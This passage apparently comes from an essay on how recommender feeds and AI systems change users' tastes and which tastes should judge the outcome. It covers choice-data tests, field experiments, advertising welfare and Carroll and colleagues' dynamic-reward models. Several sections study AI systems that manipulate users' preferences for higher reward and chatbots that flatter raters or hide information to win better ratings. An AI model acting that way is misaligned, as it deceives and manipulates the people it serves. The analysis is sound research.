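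Some comparisons don't depend on how the tests are weighted. Suppose the company changed Ines's feed to explain each suggestion and let her ask for fewer fights. If the feed then did better on endorsement and control and no worse on the other tests, it would be more legitimate under any weighting. A regulator could ask for such changes without deciding how feeds compare with piano teachers.

Another reply is to judge an upbringing by what it leaves the child able to do later. Dold and Schubert (2018) describe the self as a capacity to keep learning new preferences and reflecting on them. By this standard, the piano teacher did well if Ines could later give up Bach for jazz, even though she had no say at eight. A feed would do badly if it left her unable to sit through anything longer than a clip, because it would be harder for her to discover what else she might like.

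Ammann accepts that judging by process rules out some changes that would have good results. Suppose someone could press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. Her standard would forbid pressing it, even if the result were good, unless the button worked through a process that made the change legitimate for everyone involved.

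## Whether choice data can tell learning a taste from changing it

To judge how Ines acquired her taste for boxing, we first have to know that she did acquire it and that the feed contributed. Her clicks alone can't establish either. If she clicks on more and more fights, the feed may have learned a taste she already had, created a new one, or just shown her more fights.

### Three explanations for the same clicks

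Suppose a group of new users makes 50% of its clicks on fights in the first week and 80% in the tenth. The remaining clicks go to cooking lessons. Every menu holds ten videos, and each user clicks one. In this invented example, any of three accounts would produce exactly these figures:

- **Discovery.** Users are always four times as likely to click a given fight as a given lesson. The feed knows nothing about them at first and offers two fights and eight lessons, which attract equal numbers of clicks. By the tenth week it offers five of each, and four clicks in five go to fights.
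- **Creation.** The feed always offers five of each. Users have no preference at first, but by the tenth week they are four times as likely to click a given fight as a given lesson.
- **Exposure.** Users have no preference in either week and click at random. The feed offers five fights at first and eight at the end.

Researchers could tell these accounts apart by occasionally replacing the feed's menu with five fights and five lessons drawn at random from a fixed catalogue:

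| | Clicks on fights, feed's menus | Clicks on fights, random menus |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 50%, then 80% | 80%, then 80% |
| Creation | 50%, then 80% | 50%, then 80% |
| Exposure | 50%, then 80% | 50%, then 50% |

Feeds vary which fights people see, in what order and at what time of night, as well as how many, so a log of past menus is not enough. A feed that offered five fights in both weeks, but picked more gripping ones in the tenth week, would appear to have created a taste. Drawing fights at random from a fixed catalogue makes them equally gripping on average in both weeks.

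A rise from 50% to 80% on random menus could still have a cause other than the feed, such as a televised title fight that everyone was talking about. The researchers need a second group that never uses the feed but clicks on the same kind of random menus at the start and the end. If that group goes from 50% to 70%, the feed accounts for only 10 of the 30 points. The comparison also allows for the effect of the random menus themselves, which expose both groups to a little boxing.

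An unexposed group can also reveal a feed's influence when the clicks of the feed's users stay the same. Suppose those users click on fights 80% of the time in both weeks, while the unexposed group drops from 80% to 60%. The feed has then sustained a taste that would otherwise have faded, although it would seem only to have discovered that taste if we looked at the users' clicks alone.

Choices from random menus can't show whether a user came to like boxing or found out that she would have liked it all along. In both cases she ends up clicking on more fights, and both changes count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition.

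Since influence can help or harm, even an exact figure of 10 points wouldn't show whether the feed had done its users any good.

### Testing for habits

Most feeds have no random menus on record, so it is worth asking how far economists can get with ordinary choices. GARP, the test for a single stable ranking, gives no clue to how tastes might have changed. One possibility is habit, where what a person consumed earlier affects what she wants now, according to a rule that stays the same. Crawford (2010), in *Habits Revealed*, works out which records of purchases fit such a rule. In the simplest version, a person's satisfaction in each period is

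u(cₜ, aₜ, aₜ₋₁)

where cₜ is her consumption of ordinary goods, aₜ is her consumption of the habit-forming good, and aₜ₋₁ is how much of that good she consumed in the previous period. As in Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction, she knows how the habit works and plans her spending accordingly.

Nobody can observe how much last quarter's cigarettes matter to a smoker, so Crawford splits the price of a packet into what it is worth to the smoker now and the value of its after-effect, which is negative for a harmful habit. If a packet costs 4 euros and she would pay 1 euro to avoid the after-effect, smoking it must be worth 5 euros to her now. Her purchase record fits the theory if some discount rate and some set of these hidden values, which a computer can search for, satisfy the theory's conditions in every period.

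In a 2009 draft of the article, Crawford tested 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, each followed for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. He also calculated how often each test would catch a household that spent its money at random. The right-hand column turns those figures into pass rates:

| | Households that passed | Random spending that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| GARP | 97.2% | 96.1% |
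| Lifetime planning without habits | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Lifetime planning with a tobacco habit | 24.4% | 24.6% |

Allowing for a habit raises the pass rate about fivefold, but it also makes the test easier to pass. These households passed no more often than random spending would have, so the increase is not good evidence for habits. Crawford reports that half of the households that failed would have passed if the interest rate were changed by half a percentage point. That may mean the theory is nearly right, or that it is easy to satisfy.

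Crawford warns that a pass does not show that the habits model is correct, since some households pass all three tests. In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, Crawford and Polisson (2013) prove that no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish habit from anticipation, in which future consumption affects what a person wants now. Ines might watch a fight tonight because she watched one yesterday or because she is looking forward to one tomorrow.

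If her viewing passed a demanding test for habits, that would suggest that one fixed rule connects her past viewing to what she wants now. But the test takes her past viewing as given, so the result would be the same whether she searched for her first fight video or the feed played it automatically.

### The smallest change of taste

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, let tastes change freely and then look for the smallest change that would explain a person's purchases. They write her utility in period t as

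uₜ(q) = v(q) + αₜq₁

Here q is everything she buys, v is a fixed utility function, q₁ is the quantity of one good, and αₜ is her extra taste for that good. They set α to zero in the first period and choose the later values that minimize the sum of their squares.

In the earlier record that failed GARP, Ines bought 4 lessons and 2 clips in January, then 2 lessons and 4 clips in June, although lessons had become cheaper and clips more expensive. If only her taste for clips changed, the smallest change that explains both purchases makes one more clip worth 2 euros more to her than it would have been with her January tastes, and 2 euros is the full price of a clip in June.

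Her other record passed GARP, so it can be explained without any change in her tastes. But the same purchases also fit a change in tastes that took her from spending 60% of her money on lessons to spending 40%. The method finds the smallest change in tastes that could explain her purchases, and the true change may be much larger.

Adams and colleagues prove that if a person buys a different quantity of some good in every period, changes in her taste for that good alone can explain everything she buys, so such a record cannot count against the method either. The economist has to choose that good beforehand. Either a growing taste for clips or a declining taste for lessons would explain Ines's failing record.

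This decision is easier to defend for tobacco, because people were learning about its dangers. Adams and colleagues used British spending surveys from 1980 to 2000 to study people who were 25 to 35 in 1980. Each survey sampled different households, so the estimates describe groups and assume that individuals kept their rank within them.

Tobacco became more expensive relative to other goods over the period, but the price rise alone could not explain any group's behaviour. Among light and moderate smokers, those who had stayed at school beyond the minimum leaving age turned against tobacco significantly more than those who had not. Among heavy smokers, the difference was not significant. For the less educated heavy smokers, the estimated change in taste could have been zero in several periods.

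More educated people were also more likely to know that smoking causes heart disease. This suggests that information changed tastes, but Adams and colleagues leave a formal test to later work. Their method separates the effects of prices and tastes but doesn't identify what changed the tastes. To use it on a free feed, an economist would need records of the options each viewer had, because there are no prices from which to infer them.

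### Separating preferences from errors

Even random menus measure only what people click, and a click can be a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores what happens to her, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all of her skill and all of her errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π:

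p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. If Ines always picks the fight, for example, she might like fights and choose well. She might hate them and always choose what she likes least. Or she might care about nothing and click on fights by reflex. More observations wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

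It is natural to reply that we should accept the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Turning a lover of fights who chooses well into a hater who chooses badly takes only two minus signs, so the two descriptions are about equally short. The reflex is also among the simplest. A more believable account, on which Ines enjoys fights, values sleep more and finds it hard to stop at midnight, needs a longer program because it has to specify how strong each weakness is. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language.)

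Nobody seriously thinks that Ines hates fights, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't suggest that anyone should. They conclude that people who judge each other's preferences must be relying on shared assumptions that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and several have been useful:

- People make mistakes at random and choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the Ines who hates fights, but it treats any regular mistake as a preference. If she stays up late every night, she must value it.
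- People make errors of a known kind, such as giving too little weight to the future. Researchers can then estimate a person's preferences and the size of her error together.
- People can often recognise irrationality in others. Their judgments frequently agree, although they vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

The click example also needs such an assumption. When users go from clicking on fights 50% of the time to 80% on random menus, they may have come to like fights more, or they may just find them harder to resist, in which case p has changed and R has not. To read the rise as a change in preference, researchers have to assume that users are equally prone to error in both weeks. They can make this assumption more plausible by switching off autoplay, offering the menus at midday and stating how long each video lasts.

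In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use the same division to describe how a system might manipulate someone by pushing her into situations where her behaviour serves her own reward function very badly. A feed could do this to Ines by targeting her when she is tired, without changing what she likes.

### Models of how feeds change tastes

Instead of inferring a change afterwards, researchers can try to model the exposure step of the loop, the function h that nobody has written down for Ines. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, propose describing the whole loop as two linked systems, the user and the software, whose states change over time. Their simplest example is about boredom. If xₜ is a viewer's attention span and yₜ is the quality of the video she sees, then

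Watch time = yₜxₜ

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + yₜ

With quality fixed at 1, her attention span settles at 2, and she watches each video for, say, 2 minutes. If the company halves the quality, she watches the next video for 1 minute, the one after for 45 seconds, and eventually each one for 30 seconds. A company that measured only the first response would think it had lost half her watch time, but it will eventually lose three quarters.

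The 0.5 in this example is made up, which is typical of the difficulty. Dean and colleagues find that most models of recommenders aim to predict or control effects on society, and they see room for more work on monitoring real interactions. They also point out that common recommender designs treat viewers' preferences as fixed, so the software's own estimates cannot represent the change that researchers want to measure.

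*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) is an early attempt to estimate such changes from real records. It proposes training a model on users' past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would shift their preferences before the company releases it. The designers then decide which shifts they consider safe and train the recommender to stay within them. According to the paper, these recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour, such as making users more predictable, and still kept users engaged. But the method depends on the model's accuracy, and if past feeds never showed anyone fights for a month, the records contain little evidence of what that would do.

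Researchers have also replaced users with language models, which act as film viewers in *SimUSER* (2025). When a recommender offered 50 of these simulated viewers only action and horror films, they tended to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. Psychologists have found a similar effect of repeated exposure in people, so the simulation may be realistic in this respect. But it can't show how large the effect is in people, and *SimUSER* calls for more validation.

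### What field experiments have found

Experiments on real platforms avoid this problem, but *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that even large ones have reached opposite conclusions about how recommenders affect people. Two recent experiments show how much such conclusions depend on interpretation.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran for about a week in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group, the platform ranked these videos higher between one and five in the morning, stopping for each person once they had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 others. In the first group, 18% received a reminder, and in the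 second, 2% did.

The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues favour discovery as the explanation. They think the recommender had shown some people too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them, and that their response to the reminders corrected this.

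A clip of less than thirty seconds probably didn't create a taste for celebrities, which supports Luo and colleagues' explanation of how the effect began. The following weeks are harder to interpret, because the recommender gave more weight to related videos and people who watched more of them may have come to like them more. Luo and colleagues argue that the changes in people's feeds and in how they responded to different kinds of video help to rule out simple persuasion or novelty. But a taste that grew with exposure would also have led people to watch more and the recommender to offer more. Random menus of videos before and after the campaign would have helped to separate these explanations.

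In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied an Indian platform that she calls TipTop. For a month, the platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept theirs. Kalra focused mainly on abusive posts about minorities. Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer of these posts and shared 20% fewer, but they were 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. Users who had seen the most abusive posts before the experiment looked for posts that the feed no longer showed them. Those who had seen very few now saw more but did not share more.

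Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes largely determine what they do. A survey supports this, since it found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, though it could have detected one of 5 percentage points. Her model gives weaker support. It implies that a 1% fall in exposure reduces sharing by only 0.16%, but it assumes that preferences for content are fixed, so it can't test whether they are.

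Her experiment also began with people who already used the platform, so months or years of personalised feeds may have shaped their tastes before it started. It shows what happened when they lost those feeds for a month, but a taste that a feed took much longer to create might hardly change in that time.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out what a particular feed does to tastes, researchers would recruit people who had never used it and randomly assign them to the feed or to a specified alternative, such as a chronological feed or no app. Both groups would click on items from random menus, drawn from the same catalogue, at the start and after ten weeks. They would repeat the test a month or two after the feed's users had stopped using it, to see whether any change lasted. The company would keep these clicks out of the feed's record so that they didn't affect later recommendations.

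Each member of a third group could receive the menus that the feed had put together for someone in the first group. She would see just as much boxing, but the menus would not respond to her clicks. If tastes changed more in the first group than in this one, the feed's adaptation to each person would have changed tastes beyond what exposure alone did.

The researchers would also have to follow people who stopped using the app. In Kalra's experiment, random feeds reduced total time on the platform by 35%, and the people most affected moved to other apps. If the users who disliked watching fights left first, the remaining users would seem to have acquired a taste for fights.

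The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If each person makes one click at the end, about 300 in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 70% and 80%. Detecting a difference between 50% and 52% would take about 10,000 in each. Small effects may still matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

Companies could run this experiment most easily. According to Kalra, platforms like TipTop often mix a few random posts into personalised feeds to learn what people like, so some already have part of the data. They would still need an unexposed group, and they might not want to publish a finding that their feeds change people's tastes.

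Without the company's help, outside researchers could pay people to stay off an app and show them random menus on a separate website. But people may click differently there than they do on the app, and the researchers couldn't create the replays without access to the feed. They could run the full experiment with a willing company, as Kalra did with hers. If the company refused, a regulator would have to order it to cooperate.

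## Whether earlier or later tastes should judge the outcome

Suppose such an experiment showed that the feed had changed Ines's tastes. To say whether the change was good for her, an economist would still have to decide which tastes to judge it by. Let A be an evening of cooking lessons and B an evening of fights, with these invented scores:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| January tastes | 5 | 3 |
| June tastes | 4 | 9 |

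Ines watches A in January and B in June. By her January tastes, A is worth 5 and B is worth 3, so the switch leaves her 2 worse off. By her June tastes, A is worth 4 and B is worth 9, so it leaves her 5 better off. One could also compare the 5 she got from A in January with the 9 she got from B in June, a realised gain of 4.

The realised gain means something only if a point in January is worth the same as a point in June, and we can't tell that from her choices. If we halve both June scores, B still scores above A and the predicted choices are the same. The switch is still a gain by her June tastes, now of 2.5. But she goes from 5 in January to 4.5 in June, so the realised gain of 4 becomes a loss of 0.5. To rely on the realised change, an economist would need a measure that means the same thing at both dates, such as Kahneman's record of how a person feels from moment to moment.

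### Advertising judged twice

In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) assumed that advertising changes people's tastes, and judged its effects first by the tastes people had before it and then by the tastes they had after it. Each judgment used a single set of tastes, so they never had to compare welfare under one set with welfare under the other. They concluded that the market produces too much advertising even by the later tastes, and even if the advertiser's profits count as a social gain. In a wide range of plausible circumstances, a small amount of advertising has to be profitable to benefit society, but being profitable is not enough. They first studied a monopoly, and found a stronger case for excess in markets with several firms.

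A made-up example shows how advertising can pay the company and still fail by both standards. A company sells 1,000 boxing passes at 10 euros each, and each costs 4 euros to supply. It then spends 500 euros on a campaign and sells 1,050 passes at 10.30 euros. Its earnings before the cost of the campaign rise from 6,000 euros to 6,615, so the campaign leaves it 115 euros better off. But 300 of those euros come from charging 30 cents more for the 1,000 passes it was already selling, which is a loss to the buyers. The only thing society has gained is 50 more passes. Buyers value these at close to the price, say 9.85 euros on average by the earlier tastes and 10.45 by the later ones:

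| | Earlier tastes | Later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 50 more passes | €492.50 | €522.50 |
| Cost of supplying them | −€200.00 | −€200.00 |
| Cost of the campaign | −€500.00 | −€500.00 |
| Net effect | −€207.50 | −€177.50 |

The two verdicts are close because a small campaign mostly wins over people who were almost willing to buy anyway. If the campaign had cost 200 euros, it would have been a net gain by both the earlier and later tastes. At 310 euros, it would have been a net loss of 17.50 by the earlier tastes and a net gain of 12.50 by the later ones. The argument also depends on the price rising, because otherwise the company takes nothing extra from its existing buyers.

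Fisher and McGowan (1979), in *Advertising and Welfare*, replied that this overstates the case. Their objection, as Alston, Chalfant and Piggott (1997) recount it in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, was that Dixit and Norman had left out any effect of advertising itself on utility. Suppose the campaign raised what people would pay for each of the first 1,000 passes by 60 cents. If they would pay more because they now enjoy the passes more, the campaign adds another 600 euros of value, and its net effect by the later tastes changes from a loss of 177.50 euros to a gain of 422.50 euros.

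Dixit and Norman answered that the real issue was whether people have preferences about advertising itself or whether advertising only shifts their preferences among goods. They suspected that some people would choose the first view once they saw what followed from the second. Alston and colleagues think Becker and Murphy confirmed that prediction by treating an advertisement as a good that people consume alongside the product.

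The disputed 600 euros is the same kind of quantity as the rise in Ines's score for fights from 3 to 9, and measuring it in euros doesn't make it comparable over time. Someone may pay 60 cents more because she enjoys boxing more, or because the campaign has made her feel left out when she misses a match. In the first table, the change in Ines's tastes also lowered her score for the cooking lessons she already had from 5 to 4.

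Bagwell's *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* distinguishes persuasive, informative and complementary views of advertising. Dixit and Norman's argument is about persuasion. If the campaign had only told people that the passes existed, their tastes would have stayed the same and they would have been better informed, which would be a good reason to judge the outcome by what they wanted afterwards.

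Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found a gap even in the argument from later tastes. Dixit and Norman assumed that before an advertising campaign, the goods already went to the people who would value them most after it. With more than one consumer, this is generally untrue. Suppose a hall has one seat left for a match. Before the campaign, Tomas would pay 12 euros for it and Ines 8, so Tomas gets it. Afterwards, he would still pay 12 but she would pay 20, so she gets it. The hall sells one seat either way, but by the later tastes, the seat now goes to someone who values it 8 euros more. Dixit and Norman's calculation leaves out this gain.

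Counting the direct effect of advertising can make it look worse. Goddard (1996), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, gives an example while commenting on an earlier version of Alston and colleagues' work on Australian meat advertising. She reports that Dixit and Norman's method found less than a tenth of the consumer losses that Alston and colleagues found when they included the direct effect. The difference was large enough to turn a net benefit to society into a net loss. Alston and colleagues also note that people with a fixed budget can't buy more of one product without buying less of something else, so studying one product at a time can mislead.

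### When both sets of tastes agree

Some verdicts don't depend on which tastes we use. Write U_J for Ines's January scores and U_N for her June scores. A change from x to y is a firm improvement if

U_J(y) > U_J(x) and U_N(y) > U_N(x)

Suppose the feed had instead led her to C, a series that teaches viewers to follow a boxing match, worth 6 by her January tastes and 7 by her June tastes. C beats the cooking lessons by both sets of tastes. Halving the June scores wouldn't change this, because the rule never compares a January score with a June one. But the rule can't rank the fights relative to either the cooking lessons or C. If the feed could offer only one of the three, the rule would eliminate the cooking lessons but wouldn't settle the choice between the fights and C.

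Agreement between Ines's January and June judgments of the outcome is also less reassuring if the feed had already shaped her tastes by January. And if she had watched something else since then, she might have judged the outcome differently in June.

### Adding changing tastes to the model

Carroll and colleagues examine the same problem for AI systems that people train to satisfy users. The usual training model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, which may change the situation and earns a score, and the system tries to make the total as large as possible. A single scoring rule applies throughout. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward version lets the scoring rule change, using two functions:

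- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with a person whose tastes are θ, leads to situation s′ and tastes θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that tastes θ give to that step.

The same step can now have several scores, so an instruction to maximise the total is incomplete until someone decides which scores to add up. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every set of tastes the person could come to have.

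Bob, whose tastes reverse once an AI system exposes him to conspiracy theories, is such a case. His score for being left alone drops from 10 to −100, and his score for exposure rises from −100 to 100. If the system leaves him alone for a step, his original tastes return. Suppose it adds up his scores as they arise, so that the tastes he has at each step judge that step:

| Number of steps | Total if the system never exposes him | Total if it always exposes him |
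|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first exposure is worth −100 and each later one is worth 100, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start. Ten steps of exposure are worth −1,000 by his original tastes and 1,000 by his later ones. The total of 800 mixes the two sets of tastes, as does Ines's realised gain of 4.

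Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained over many steps usually evaluate each step by the user's tastes at that moment. The reward at each step is a click or some other sign of engagement from the user at the time. Engineers who choose this reward are in effect choosing current tastes as the standard, though they may not have meant to.

### Why planning further ahead favours influence

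Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's case is one of many. Their theorem covers a person who starts with one set of tastes and can acquire one other, in a model with finitely many situations and actions. Nothing happens by chance, only a particular action by the system can change her tastes, and the change is permanent. Let r₀ be the best long-run average score per step if her tastes never change, judged by her original tastes. Let r₁ be an average that the system could achieve after changing them, judged by her new tastes. Then:

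If r₁ > r₀, every policy that maximises the total over a long enough period changes her tastes.

The reason is that the loss from changing her is limited, while the higher average continues for as long as the system plans ahead. Suppose Ines would score every video at 10 if the feed left her tastes alone. The feed could instead show her a video she scores at −490, after which she would score every video at 11. Over H videos, the totals are 10H and −490 + 11(H − 1), and the second is larger once H reaches 502, which takes about seven weeks at ten videos an evening. If she scored the first video at −980 instead, changing her tastes would still produce the larger total, but the feed would have to plan further ahead.

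The theorem does not show that the change would be bad for Ines, since a tutor who puts her through fifty dull lessons before she comes to love proofs may satisfy the same condition. The theorem also assumes that scores before and after the change are comparable. If we halved the new scores, the new average would be 5.5, the condition would fail, and the feed would no longer gain by changing her.

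Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives, since a system trained to plan only ten steps ahead can't learn a plan that takes fifty. But it creates others. A recommender that optimizes for only the next click will choose clickbait, because the viewer's loss of trust comes later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods. They conclude that no planning period removes every incentive for undesirable influence.

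### Eight choices of whose tastes count

They then compare eight objectives that a designer could give a system:

| Objective | Whose tastes judge | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each step | It can pay to make her easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | It can entrench them, or leave her unhappy later |
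| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | It gives up on improving on that course, and can still lead to bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, but the system may not alter how her tastes develop | It rules out good influence too, and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | It still permits clickbait, and the system is less capable |
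| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still change her tastes |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

People often judge an experience better afterwards than in advance, which is the appeal of using final tastes. But a system that uses them will expose Bob even if it has only one step, because he will then score the exposure at 100. Carroll and colleagues think something similar happens when companies train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. A chatbot can earn a better rating by flattering the raters or hiding information, and it has already influenced them by the time they rate it.

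Judging outcomes by a person's initial tastes can still give an AI system a reason to change those tastes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he will hate it. An assistant that serves his initial tastes will change them by pushing him into poetry, and will keep him there although he then scores each step at −10.

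Initial tastes can also be a poor standard. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what Charlie wanted when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them without it. Asking him again later might not help, because by then the chatbot could have entrenched his original preference. The same would happen with Bob if the designers first asked him what he wanted after he had become a conspiracy theorist.

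Judging the outcome by one privileged set of tastes resembles economists' search for an underlying preference. Carroll and colleagues do not object to this if the chosen tastes lead to good behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can choose them reliably in complicated cases.

### Requiring every possible taste to agree

Their own proposal, unambiguous desirability, extends the idea of agreement from two sets of tastes to all the sets that the person could come to have. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π by tastes θ, with π_noop again as the policy of inaction. A policy passes if

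EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

The rule allows the system to influence a person's tastes, as long as none of the person's possible selves would rather the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose one that can't be made better by some tastes without becoming worse by others. The rule compares scores only within one set of tastes, so it needs no common scale.

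The system has to leave Bob alone, which seems right. The drawback is that an AI trainer also can't nudge Diana, the tired woman, to exercise, because her scores are the same as Bob's.

Each additional set of tastes can also rule out a policy. The boxing series passed when only Ines's January and June tastes counted. Suppose the feed could also teach her to despise sport, so that she would score the series at 1 and cooking at 2. The series would then fail, even if nobody ever meant to give her those tastes. The more ways a system could change someone, the more tests any policy has to pass. A designer could ignore tastes that only manipulation would produce, but would then have to say which tastes those were, and the rule was meant to avoid that judgment.

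Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. If only inaction passes, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. For a video feed, even that advice depends on whether inaction means a chronological feed or no app. They think designers must choose between systems that do little but are clearly beneficial and systems that rely on contested judgments about which influence is acceptable. Better data on what people want wouldn't remove the choice, because the model already assumes that the designer knows every set of tastes and how each one changes. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose tastes should count.

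Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, treats the problem as a kind of externality. An ordinary externality, such as smoke from a factory, affects how well off people are by their own preferences. Perrier defines a manipulation externality as an action that alters how someone forms preferences, so that she wants different things within her budget, when the change is not priced, compensated or governed by rights. Economists can't treat this like smoke, because it changes the preferences they would use to measure the damage.

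Perrier also describes a "welfare selector", a rule for choosing which of several preference rankings to use in each context. The rule must depend on facts that the public can check, and the rankings it selects must agree on which affordable alternatives, if any, the person would prefer to what she has. This agreement is narrower than the kind Carroll and colleagues demand, but someone still has to write the rule. It would also miss some cases. Perrier counts a change of preferences as benign, in the technical sense that market prices still support the outcome, if the person ends up wanting nothing else she can afford. A feed that made Ines perfectly content with whatever it supplied would meet that description.

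### Past desires and future selves

Philosophers debated how much weight earlier and later selves deserve long before the question arose for recommender systems. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where Derek's story originates, Parfit asks whether a desire that someone held for years and then lost still gives him a reason to act. He distinguishes desires that depend on their own persistence, such as wanting to swim when the moon rises only if one still feels like it then, from desires that don't, such as wanting to be a poet whether or not one will always want to be.

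This distinction suggests that we should use Ines's January tastes to judge some things and not others. Her January wish to watch cooking lessons in June presumably assumed that she would still enjoy them, so letting her watch something else doesn't wrong her January self. But she may also have wanted never to become someone who enjoys seeing people hurt, and meant that wish to hold even if she became one. Both wishes may have led to the same taps in January, so an economist would have to ask her which wishes she meant to count only if she still had them.

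The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise, and also change what she cares about. Paul's example is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted recommends it, but they now judge it by the preferences they have as vampires. Before accepting, a person can't know what life as a vampire would be like for her, and her preferences would be different afterwards. Paul's argument raises doubt about whether Ines could have known in January about the 9 in the first table.

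Paul thinks a person facing such a choice can decide whether she wants to discover what she would become. This may help someone deciding whether to have a child, another of Paul's examples, but it is less help to an outsider who has to judge the outcome. The difficulty is also much smaller for boxing clips than for vampirism, since Ines could have watched a few clips in January and asked friends why they liked boxing. It would be more serious if years on the feed changed her in ways that no short trial could reveal.

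Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people decide by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. In the opening example, let w be the weight on Ines's January tastes and 1 − w the weight on her June tastes. The switch from cooking to fights is an improvement if

5(1 − w) − 2w > 0

which holds when w is below 5/7, or about 0.71. A weighted average gives an answer where requiring agreement does not, but it needs comparable scales. If we halve the June scores again, the threshold for w falls to 5/9, or about 0.56. With w = 0.6, the switch would then be an improvement on the original scale and a mistake on the other. Pettigrew defends such comparisons between selves, and anyone who uses his method has to.

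The choice of weights matters as much as the choice of scales. If Ines gave every month of her life the same weight, tastes she acquired young and kept for decades would nearly always outweigh the tastes they replaced. A company would then have a better defence for changing her tastes at fifteen than at fifty, for much the same reason that planning further ahead favoured exposing Bob. Giving less weight to tastes that someone else induced would avoid this, but would require judging how she acquired each taste.

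### Choosing one's own outlook

Bernheim later worked with other economists on a theory in which people do this weighing themselves. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose that people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their own experiences. Someone considering a new worldview judges the future partly by the one she has now and partly by the one she expects to have. With λ as the weight on her current worldview, Bernheim and colleagues score a future option x as

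λ · U(current, x) + (1 − λ) · U(anticipated, x)

They call the trait behind λ mindset flexibility, and a more flexible person has a lower λ. Suppose Ines could choose in January between keeping her tastes and watching A, and adopting her June tastes and watching B:

| λ | Keep January tastes, watch A | Adopt June tastes, watch B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |

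She adopts the new tastes if λ is below 2/3. With λ = 1 she judges only by her January tastes and sees a loss of 2. With λ = 0 she sees the realised gain of 4, so the theory also treats the two scales as comparable. The gain of 5 by June tastes alone never appears, because it compares watching fights with watching cooking for someone who already prefers fights.

Bernheim and colleagues use the theory to explain why some people keep their worldview and others change it. A sufficiently inflexible person will keep a worldview if the option they like best under it would be less satisfying under any other. But if another worldview would make every option more satisfying, even a very inflexible person who looks ahead will eventually adopt it through partial changes.

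Suppose cooking scored 6 instead of 4 under Ines's June tastes, so that she would enjoy both kinds of evening more than she does now, and her λ is 0.9. She would refuse to adopt those tastes all at once, because fights would then score only 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 5 if she kept her current tastes. But if she adopted them only in part, she would still choose cooking and would enjoy it slightly more. Each partial change makes the next one more acceptable, and she switches to fights only at the end.

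In the theory, Ines makes these changes herself and foresees where they lead. If a feed led her through the same steps without her noticing, she would end up with the same tastes without ever weighing one outlook against the other. An economist could use her λ to work out whether she would have accepted the change had she foreseen it. But λ describes how much weight she gives her current outlook, not how much she ought to give it. Bernheim and colleagues also consider people who can change their flexibility along with their worldview. If the feed had made Ines more flexible by June, the economist would have to choose between her January λ and her June one.

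## How far choices and welfare diverge in social media and chatbots

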